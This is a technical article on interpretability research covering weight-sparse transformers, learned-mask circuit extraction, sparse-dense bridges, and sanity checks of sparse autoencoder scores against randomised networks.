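Counting weights shows why this might work. Suppose one neuron detects a feature and three later neurons use it. If the feature has its own residual channel, the first neuron needs one weight to write to the channel and the others need one weight each to read it, for a total of four. If the feature is spread over 50 channels, each neuron needs 50 weights, for a total of 200. A dense network has those weights anyway, so it can spread the feature without adding any. Under a tight limit on nonzero weights, spreading the feature takes 196 weights away from the rest of the network, which raises the loss, so training tends to give features their own channels.

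For this to work, a zero in a channel must stay zero. Many transformers use a normalisation step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of all the channels and so turns zeros into other numbers. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm, which keeps zeros at zero because it only rescales the channels.

The limit discourages superposition but does not rule it out, because a neuron with four inputs can still respond to two unrelated things. In the circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suspect that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be efficient.

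### Measuring circuit size with a learned mask

The measurement uses 20 small Python tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to decide from a file's name whether to open the file for reading or writing. In a third, it has to choose "enumerate" if a loop has two variables and "range" if it has one.

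For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. They divided the network into nodes, such as individual neurons, channels inside an attention head, and channels where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A mask switches each node on or off. A node that is off is held at its average value over the pretraining data instead of being set to zero, which is known as mean ablation. The same mask applies to every prompt and token, so the result is one circuit for the whole task, whereas some other methods produce a different circuit for each input.

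There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the researchers trained the mask by gradient descent. Each node has a parameter θ between −1 and 1, and is on when θ is above zero. Training minimises the task loss plus a small penalty for each node that is on.

An on/off switch gives training no gradient, because moving θ from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the hard switch when running the model but computed gradients using the slope of a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around θ = 0. With the curve at its standard width, the slope at θ = 0.3 is about 0.24. This gradient is slightly wrong, since it belongs to a different function, but it usually points in a useful direction. If a node reduces the task loss by more than the penalty for keeping it, θ rises. Otherwise θ falls below zero and the node switches off. The sigmoid's slope is also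 nonzero when θ is negative, so a node that has switched off can switch back on.

After the mask was trained, the researchers adjusted the number of nodes until the task loss was 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's outputs, because pruning left its confidence badly calibrated. They say they are unsure whether this is justified in general. The search is sensitive to its settings, so they ran it 256 times for each pair of model and task. The search found much smaller circuits than the usual shortcut of ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

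The size of a circuit is the number of its edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

On average, the circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

However, counting edges favours sparse models. Suppose a circuit has 20 nodes in one layer and 20 in the next. A dense model connects every pair, giving 400 edges, while a sparse model might have 25 edges among the same 40 nodes, or 16 times fewer. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports something similar in pruned image models, where circuits had fewer weights only because the models did. A circuit with few edges is still easier to trace by hand, so the measure is useful, but part of the gain follows directly from the sparsity constraint.

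Each circuit is sufficient for its task by construction, because the search stops only when the circuit reaches the target loss with the rest of the network held at its average values. Ablating only the circuit, a separate test of whether it is necessary, made performance on the task collapse.

Neither test guarantees that the circuit works the same way inside the full model. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other random inputs instead of a single average. It also requires that activations be interchangeable if they supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass, and *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* argues that the mask can find circuits that the model does not use.

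They rejected an easier test, activation patching, which swaps in activations from a paired prompt, such as one in which a variable holds a string instead of a set. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. The circuits found this way scored well but were unsatisfying.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a network with a fixed total number of weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality, probably because there were more possible places for each connection. Longer training improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

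The effect of sparsity also depends on the measure. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, to test whether "on" and "off" were enough to describe each node. The results were noisy, but the two-value restriction tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the pattern for circuit size. A sparser network may have fewer connections to trace but carry more information in the exact value of each node.

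The dense models used for comparison were also trained. The appendices compare dozens of training settings, from the learning rate to the number of weights each neuron must keep, but include no sparse network with random weights. The 16-fold figure therefore shows the effect of adding the sparsity constraint to ordinary training, but not how small a circuit the same search would find in an untrained sparse network.

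### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, is the clearest example. A Python string can be written as 'hello' or "hello", but the closing quotation mark has to match the opening one. The task always places the string directly after an opening parenthesis, because the tokenizer then treats the parenthesis and the quotation mark as one token.

OpenAI describes the computation in four steps. First, the embedding of the opening token writes to one residual channel for a single quotation mark and to another for a double one. Next, two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels into a detector, which is positive for either kind of mark, and a classifier, whose sign shows which kind it is. As a simplified example, the opening mark of "hello" gives a detector value of 1 and a classifier value of +1, while the opening mark of 'hello' gives 1 and −1. Ordinary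 letters give 0 for both.

An attention head in layer 10, counting from zero, carries out the third step. It uses the detector as the key at each earlier token, so the query from the last token of the string matches the opening quotation mark and not the letters in between. The head then copies the classifier's value, roughly +1 or −1, to that last token. In the final step, a positive value raises the probability of a closing double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the probability of a closing single one.

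The query seems to be the same at every token, as if the head always searched for the last quotation mark. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the query with a constant throughout the pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore accounts for most, but not quite all, of the query's effect.

One of the circuit's nodes, the channel through which the head writes its answer, also tracks quote type outside the task. Across ordinary Python code, its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this node as an especially clean example.

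### Counting brackets

In Python, a list such as [1, 2] ends with one bracket, while a list of lists such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]] ends with two. To choose the ending, the model has to keep track of how deeply the brackets are nested.

In the circuit, each opening bracket produces a signal, which an attention head in layer 2 averages over all the tokens so far. The head writes the result to residual channel 1249, where a larger value means deeper nesting. An attention head in layer 4 then favours the double bracket only when this value is above a threshold.

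An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. If the nested list continues to 20 tokens with no new brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit misclassifies it as flat.

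Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. On long nested lists, the model closed only one bracket, and the errors tracked the value in channel 1249. In a second attack, the researchers placed a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, which raised the average and made the model predict a double bracket.

This is better evidence for the circuit than the ablation tests, because the search for a small mask could not have fit the full model's errors on prompts that weren't used in the search. The attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may count in a similar way. But a long list could cause errors for other reasons, and nobody traced the computation in those models.

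The circuit is also larger than described above. The part the researchers describe has 6 channels and 283 edges to the rest of the network. They left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 further edges. To simplify the description, they also removed a layer that mostly amplified the signal in channel 1249, and scaled up the signal to compensate. Rescaling can hide superposition, so they first checked that a simple linear function of the earlier signal could replace the layer with little loss.

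They only partly explain how the model does a third task, remembering whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieves the type. The seven channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* makes the weights behind the bracket and variable circuits public, so others can repeat these experiments.

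### What sparse training costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips can't easily take advantage of the zeros, because they get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. The matrix units of Nvidia's H100 chip perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either multiply mostly zeros or use its slower parts.

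During training, the optimiser also needs a gradient for every possible weight to determine which zeros should become connections, and it stores running averages for every one. Gao and colleagues think better software could recover some of the lost efficiency. They don't expect sparse models ever to become as efficient as dense ones, because even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to carry each weight separately.

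Besides the expense, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore aim for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They hope that such a model would reveal patterns to look for in larger ones.

### Bridges to dense models

That hope depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways, and there is some indirect evidence that they do. Tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are largely hard for dense models too, and the agreement is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. To link the two kinds of model more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between them called bridges.

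A bridge sits at each point between one attention or MLP block and the next. It has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Three terms join the ordinary prediction loss:

- The first penalises translation errors in both directions.
- The second runs the dense model up to some point, translates its activations, lets the sparse model finish, and penalises any difference from the dense model's own prediction.
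- The third starts with the sparse model and lets the dense one finish, with the same penalty.

With L blocks there are 2^L ways of mixing the two models. Training covers only the mixtures that switch once.

Bridges let researchers edit the dense model through the sparse one. In the string-closing task, the researchers chose a channel in the sparse model that classified the quotation mark. They measured how its value differed between a single-quoted and a double-quoted prompt, translated the difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted prompt. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second task, they edited a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. On the line "return True", the edit made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect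 was weaker.

These edits show that the channel corresponds to a direction in the dense model with the expected effect. They are weak evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, since the bridges were trained to make the two models interchangeable. A direction taken directly from the dense model's activations on the two prompts would probably also change the quotation mark. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on narrow topics that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than explaining everything a large model does.

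### Later attempts

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same kind of training on models that predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The models have eight layers and about 416 million weights, with between 0% and 90% of the weights set to zero. At 90%, about 42 million nonzero weights remain, which is within the range Gao and colleagues had reached. This is far less sparse than keeping one weight in 1,000.

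Some proofs needed a single rule and others a combination. In sparse models, Sheng and Fu ablated the components that appeared only in the circuit for a combined proof. Accuracy fell on combined proofs but was largely unchanged on single-rule proofs, so the circuits separated the two skills to some extent.

Their comparison of dense and sparse models gives less support to the idea of shared circuits. The overlap in groups of connections between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero was low, and sometimes close to chance. Many attention heads had tied importance scores. The overlap in the most important heads was high when the researchers broke the ties by a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they broke them at random.

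OpenAI names two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, and the other is to find more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They replace each weight matrix W of a trained model with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with a few inputs and a few outputs, which researchers can ablate like a neuron. They fit A and B to minimise the error on a sample of the model's real activations, so that the approximation is most accurate for activations that occur in practice.

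Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way and then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch by the method of Gao and colleagues. Both models had 26.77 million nonzero weights and almost equal losses (3.44 for the factorised model, 3.45 for the sparse one). The factorised model needed 20.6 million tokens of text on top of GPT-2's original training, while the sparse model needed 2.9 billion. Yan and colleagues have also factorised single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B.

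On two of four language tasks, the circuits were about equally good. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuit hardly hurt its performance, or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary for the task. This is only weak evidence against sparse training, because about 32% of that model's weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and it had no limit on activations. Yan and colleagues also chose circuits by ranking units by estimated effect, the shortcut that had performed much worse than a learned mask.

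Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, looked for a more efficient way to train. They started from the mixture-of-experts design common in large language models, which divides each MLP layer into many small networks called experts and runs only a few of them for each token. In their version, 38 of 768 experts run at a time. Each expert reads the whole residual stream but can write to only one channel, and no other expert in that layer can write to that channel. The weights are dense, so the chip can process them quickly.

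They trained models of this kind, with 274 million weights, on 10 billion tokens, alongside dense models that used almost the same compute per token. Their loss was slightly lower than that of the dense models, at 2.417 against 2.452. A language model then described what each output channel responded to, and the score measured how much better the description fitted that channel than others. The new design scored 0.523 and the dense one 0.375. A standard mixture of experts, in which the selected experts all write to the same channels, scored only 0.268, so running few experts at a time was not enough to make the channels readable. However, the standard version predicted best, with a loss of 2.22, so reserving a channel for each expert makes prediction worse.

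## How interpretable untrained networks look

Most comparisons of sparse and dense training set one trained network against another, so they don't show how well an untrained network would score. Researchers faced that question earlier with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer. For a photograph of a bird, a good map should highlight the bird. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score for "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly.

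### Random weights in image classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. They redrew the saliency maps after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change completely. Plain gradient maps did change. But guided backpropagation, a popular method that keeps only positive signals as it traces the answer back to the pixels, gave nearly the same maps after they had randomised the upper layers. Those maps still outlined the bird, much as a simple edge detector would.

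Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are. Only the digit can show up on the map, so the map looks sensible regardless of what the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than chance on new ones. Several methods still traced the shape of the digit. Unlike a network with random weights, this control has been fully trained, so its weights have the sizes that training produces, but its data contained nothing general to learn.

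Random networks can also be accurate with the right weights removed. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues trained a network and noted which weights ended up large without changing sign. They then reset those weights to their random starting values and set the rest to zero. With no further training, the network correctly classified about 80% of handwritten digits and 24% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 10% on either. The figures rose to 86% and 41% when the researchers replaced every remaining weight with a constant of the same sign.

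In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) searched for the best mask directly by training a score for each weight and keeping the weights with the highest scores. The weights themselves stayed at their random values. Inside a large random network, they found a subnetwork that classified photographs as accurately as a smaller, normally trained network.

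Keeping some random connections and removing others can approximate a connection the network needs. Suppose it needs one of strength 0.50 and has five random ones in parallel, with strengths 0.83, −0.41, 0.37, −0.72 and 0.09. Keeping the first, second and fifth gives 0.83 − 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.51. Five connections have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so a wide random network usually contains a good approximation to whatever the task needs. In these experiments, the learning happened in choosing the mask, because the search for it used the labels. Gao and colleagues also trained a mask on each task, so the same concern applies to their circuits, though they masked whole nodes, which left far fewer combinations to choose from.

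### Five versions of each language model

Heap and colleagues applied the randomisation test to SAEs, using Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the small models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or about 262,000 in the largest model, and 32 were active at each token.

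The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each latent. In the fuzzing test, the same model then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

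They did this for five versions of each model:

- The trained model is the one that EleutherAI released.
- The step-0 model has the random weights from which training started.
- The fully re-drawn model has new random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The overall size of the trained weights survives, but not their arrangement.
- The re-drawn model with trained embeddings keeps two learned tables, one that turns each token into a vector at the start and one that turns the final vector into a prediction. Everything between them is random.
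- The noise-fed model keeps all its trained weights, but it receives a fresh random vector each time a token appears. The word "dog" has a different vector at every occurrence, so the activations can't track the text.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomised ones overlapped across the layers, while the noise-fed model stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues also list individual scores for two latents from each of eight layers, and the averages give an idea of the sizes involved:

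| Version of Pythia-6.9B | All 16 latents | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Re-drawn, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Fully re-drawn | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Noise-fed | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With 16 latents per version, differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance. The large difference is between the step-0 model, which scores 0.84 with no trained weights, and the noise-fed model, which scores 0.49 with all of them. A high score evidently depends on each token having a consistent vector, which a random embedding table provides as well as a trained one.

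Random networks can get high scores from latents that are active on a single token. At layer 24 of the fully re-drawn model, one latent is active on the word "vegetables" and scores 0.96. At layer 28 of the model with trained embeddings, another is active on the ampersand and scores 1.00.

Latents in the trained model are often harder to describe. One at layer 28 is active in passages about Procter & Gamble, a pattern a person would notice at once. The language model described it as responding to short fragments of words, and this description scored 0.71. Similar average scores can therefore come from simple latents with accurate descriptions in the untrained network and subtler latents with poor descriptions in the trained one. Token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a latent responds to, captures some of this difference.

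A few scores are hard to explain. One latent in the fully re-drawn model is active on "cou", as in "couple", in all five passages shown for it. Its description is about polite expressions of gratitude, yet it scores 0.946. The latent may also be active on thank-you phrases in other passages, or the language model may have judged the marks by some cue that had little to do with the description.

### Reconstruction and robustness

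Heap and colleagues also compared how well SAEs rebuilt each model's activations, using explained variance and the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations. The randomised versions again looked more like the trained model than like the noise-fed one, which often scored far lower on both measures than the other four.

Another common measure is how much worse the language model predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations. This measure can't be used on random networks because their predictions are already very poor.

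The researchers checked whether the result depended on how they had set up the SAEs. They got similar results when they trained the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, which they tried in two models. They also got similar results in the 160-million-parameter model when they varied the number of SAE latents from 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream.

One of these checks raises a further doubt about auto-interpretability scores. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs, with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized ones, but their latents scored about as well. Some failures do lower the score, though. After training on only a million tokens, SAEs scored slightly lower in the early layers and much lower in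 the later ones.

In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The SAE sizes are consistent with this idea. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAE for the 70-million-parameter model has about 33,000 latents, too few to give each token its own, while the one for the largest model has about five per token. But the scores barely moved when the researchers changed the number of latents within a single model, so SAE size can't be the whole explanation.

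### Why the scale of the weights matters

Two of the randomised versions copy the mean and variance of the trained weights because training can greatly change the size of the weights, which affects how much of the original token remains in the residual stream by the later layers. For example, if a token's embedding has length 1 and each of 32 layers adds a vector of length 0.1 in a random direction, the added vectors have a combined length of about 0.57, and the embedding makes up three quarters of the total squared length. If each added vector has length 1, their combined length is about 5.7, and the embedding's share is 3%.

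In a network whose layers make only small additions, an SAE at the last layer mostly recovers the embeddings, so high scores there are weak evidence about what the random layers do to them. Matching the random weights to the trained scale makes it harder to score well just by recovering the embeddings. The difference is visible in the layer-12 latents that Heap and colleagues display, where one from the step-0 model reaches an activation of 13 and one from the re-drawn model with trained embeddings reaches 46. The re-drawn models also resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 model did on reconstruction, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in the larger models. Comparing the trained model only with the step-0 model would have mixed the effect of learning with the effect of scale.

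The re-drawn models match the trained network only partially, because a normal distribution with the same variance almost never produces the few very large weights that training can leave. Shuffled copies of the trained network, like Filan's, would keep those weights. The re-drawn models are also not strictly untrained, since the variance of each matrix comes from training, and one version also takes its two token tables from the trained network. Only the step-0 model contains nothing learned, and its scores were about as high.

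### Two possible sources of the structure

Heap and colleagues suggest two ways a random network could have the sparse structure that suits an SAE. The text may already have this structure, and random layers may preserve it. Or random layers may strengthen the structure or even create it.

Text is certainly sparse in one respect, because each position holds exactly one of about 50,000 tokens. In Pythia, the residual stream at each position therefore starts as one of about 50,000 vectors.

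A little algebra shows why a random layer need not destroy this. Let z be the list of feature strengths, most of them small, and let the columns of a matrix D be the features' directions. The activations are then x = Dz, plus a little noise. If the next layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

W changes each feature's direction to a column of WD but leaves the feature strengths z unchanged. Only a few features are still strong at a time, so an SAE can usually learn the new directions as it would have learned the old ones. For example, a feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 3 gives the activation (0, 3). If W turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), the activation becomes (3, 3), which is the same feature at strength 3 in its new direction.

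Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues tried a toy model with a ReLU. They generated 10,000 points, each with three feature strengths, and used a random matrix to compress the three features into two dimensions. They drew the strengths from a distribution with a very long tail, in which half the values are below 1, one in ten is above 9, and one in a hundred is above 99. One feature is therefore often much stronger than the other two, and many of the plotted points lie along three long arms, one for each feature.

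The researchers then passed the points through a small random network with one hidden layer, and the arms were still visible in the output. This would be expected from a ReLU network with zero or small biases, because doubling the input doubles the output, so a straight line out from the origin stays straight. Fewer points lay between the arms than before, which suggested that the random layers had strengthened the structure.

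Heap and colleagues tested this suggestion in a larger experiment. They built data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and confirmed that an SAE with a suitable penalty could recover the features almost perfectly. For comparison, they generated random noise with the same mean and spread. They passed both datasets through a random network and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. Because the true features of the outputs are unknown, they measured how sparse the SAE's latents could be at a given level of explained variance.

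The SAE could describe the structured data much more sparsely than the noise on the input, but the difference was much smaller on the output. Heap and colleagues conclude that random networks produce fairly sparse output whatever the input. They found something similar with GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Both the vectors and the matching noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

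They leave open which of the two causes matters more in the Pythia results, and the answer probably depends on the measure. Structure that a random layer creates out of noise is unrelated to the text, so it can't help a language model predict where a latent will be active. The high fuzzing scores must then come mainly from structure that was already in the text. Good reconstruction doesn't require a connection with the text, so created structure could account for part of it.

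If layers made noise sparser (the second cause), the noise-fed model should get easier to reconstruct with depth, but its reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer. This is evidence against the second cause, but it isn't decisive because that model's layers are trained rather than random.

### Where training made a difference

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights in 2023, made by shuffling a trained model's weights within each matrix. Their auto-interpretability scores did separate the trained model from the random one, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the random model's latents were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active on odd subsets of computer code or mathematical text, and the researchers could find no sensible description for them.

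The model's small size may explain part of the difference, because the gap was also wider in the smallest Pythia models. The scoring was stricter too, because it used simulation on examples with activations ranging from weak to strong. A description that names the right token but doesn't indicate how strong the activation is scores lower on simulation than on fuzzing.

Bricken and colleagues also had a way to distinguish the model's contribution from the data's without a random network. An SAE is fitted to the activations at one point, without using any information about how the rest of the model uses them. One of their latents was active on Arabic script and also raised the probability that the next token would be Arabic. The latent's response to Arabic script could reflect a pattern in the data that survived the early layers, but its effect on the next token depends on the model's output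 weights, which in a random network would have no reason to favor the same script.

Heap and colleagues also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They explain the contrast with language by noting that words are both rare and meaningful. A word like "serendipitous" seldom appears and means much the same thing each time, so a latent for that one token already looks like a concept. Useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare and don't correspond to any single symbol in the record of a game, so a random network that merely preserves its input yields no latents for them.

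The same contrast can appear within a single network, depending on what the test counts as a match. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) studied an early layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It compared the layer's 256 neurons with clusters of images that produce similar activations across the whole layer.

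Klindt and colleagues' test imitates an experiment with human participants. A program receives the nine images that most activate a neuron or cluster, and then two new images, one of which also activates it strongly. The program picks the new image that is more similar to the nine. If it usually picks correctly, the neuron or cluster must respond to something that the program's measure of similarity captures. They used three measures: average colour, visual appearance as compared by a separate trained network, and whether the images belong to the same category. For early layers, the appearance measure agreed moderately well with people's choices in an earlier study.

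In the trained classifier, clusters were easier to predict than neurons on all three measures. The researchers repeated the analysis on an untrained copy and found that clusters already had the advantage there. But the measures ranked differently in the two networks, which suggests that training contributed more than the clusters' advantage alone would indicate. Colour was a good guide to what activated a neuron or cluster in the untrained network, and category became a better guide after training.

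Both findings have a plausible explanation. The images nearest the centre of a cluster are similar in all 256 activations, while the images that most activate a neuron need to be similar in only one. Clusters should therefore look more coherent in almost any network, trained or not. Two pictures with the same overall colour also tend to produce similar outputs from any set of filters, including random ones. Training on category labels pushes a network to place a brown dog closer to a white dog than to a brown horse, which nothing in random filters would do.

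This evidence comes from one layer of one kind of classifier, and the category measure favours a network trained on those same categories. It still suggests that a useful test is to measure what kind of similarity predicts the activations, because that result differed between trained and untrained networks, while the comparison of clusters with neurons gave the same result for both.

### What a random network computes

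Heap and colleagues consider one reply to their own result: a random network also computes something. It passes on the identity of each token and may make the structure of its input sparser. On this view, if an SAE finds a latent for "vegetables" in such a network, the description and its score are both correct, because that direction in the activations does indicate the word.

Other work also suggests that random layers can be useful. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) trained only the embeddings of a transformer and left its other weights random. The models still learned tasks such as modular arithmetic. The accuracy of the masked image classifiers also depended on untrained random weights.

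The reply is a good defence of SAEs as a way to describe activations, but it doesn't support using the score as evidence of learning, because a correct description gets the same score whether the network is random or trained. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find something extra in trained models. They claim only that the average score doesn't show it, and they tested one family of models with one language model writing the descriptions. Their experiment randomises only the network under study, whereas Korznikov and colleagues leave the network trained and freeze random parts of the SAE.

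An objective that trains a network to score higher on interpretability can reward the wrong change. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the listed latents scored an average of 0.79 in the trained model and between 0.87 and 0.90 in the randomised ones, though each average covers only eight latents. If that pattern holds more widely, an objective could raise the average score by making the later layers do less, so that more of their latents respond to single words.

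## Testing the scoring method itself

Heap and colleagues randomized the network and left the measuring procedure unchanged. The reverse experiment uses a trained network and randomizes part of the procedure, such as the directions in an SAE or the description given to the scoring model. If the score hardly changes, it can't depend much on the randomized part.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

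An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder computes how active each latent is on an input, and the decoder holds the latents' directions. Ordinary training adjusts both sets. In their *Sanity Checks* paper of February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one set started at random values and stayed there, or close to there:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual. This tests how well an SAE can do without learning any directions.
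- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random combination of the network's activations. Training adjusts only the threshold for becoming active and the decoder. This tests how much the scores depend on learning when each latent should be active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which is an angle of about 37°. This tests whether small adjustments to random directions are enough.

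The third version came from an observation about ordinary training. After the first 5% of its training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, though most of its directions had barely moved. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86.

The main experiments used the middle of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token. The researchers compared the SAEs on four measures. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, and interpretability by a detection score using 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each latent. Probing finds the one latent that best predicts a concept, such as whether a product review is positive, and measures its accuracy. Editing swaps latent values to change one fact and leave others alone, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The editing score averages success at changing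 the fact and success at preserving the others.

On each measure, at least one baseline came close to the full SAE. The figures were 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these are not the results of a single baseline. For one popular SAE design, BatchTopK, the averages over three training runs were:

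| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The two fully frozen versions did much worse on reconstruction and clearly worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, but it is also the least random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the start, and training can point that component anywhere. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature lies nearly at right angles to any starting direction, so a soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature is useful, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions.

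Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than one in 10^315 that any of the 73,728 directions could match a given feature exactly. A partial match is easy, however, so the soft-frozen results show only that an SAE can score well with badly aligned directions, not that it can score well with random ones. Results under a stricter limit, which required a similarity of 0.95 and left a free component of only 0.31, are better evidence. Under that limit, editing fell to 0.681, probing to 0.637 and reconstruction to 0.691.

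The interpretability result also depends on which part of the SAE is frozen. A description covers when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the score doesn't use the decoder's directions. An SAE with a trained encoder and restricted directions should therefore score well, and some of its latents were sensible, such as one for future events and deadlines. The relevant control is the SAE with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the full SAE averaged 0.90. This score therefore depends on learning when latents should be active, but hardly at all on learning directions.

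Probing has a different weakness. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some will track a concept by luck. This raises the scores of random dictionaries and probably explains why the frozen decoder came so close.

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts intact. An edit that changed nothing would fail at the first and succeed at the second, so the lowest likely score is about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen baseline had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The full SAE of the same design scored 0.527, so it could hardly edit anything either. Near-equal editing scores on that model are therefore not very informative. The scores on Gemma's middle layer are more informative, since 0.720 is well above 0.5.

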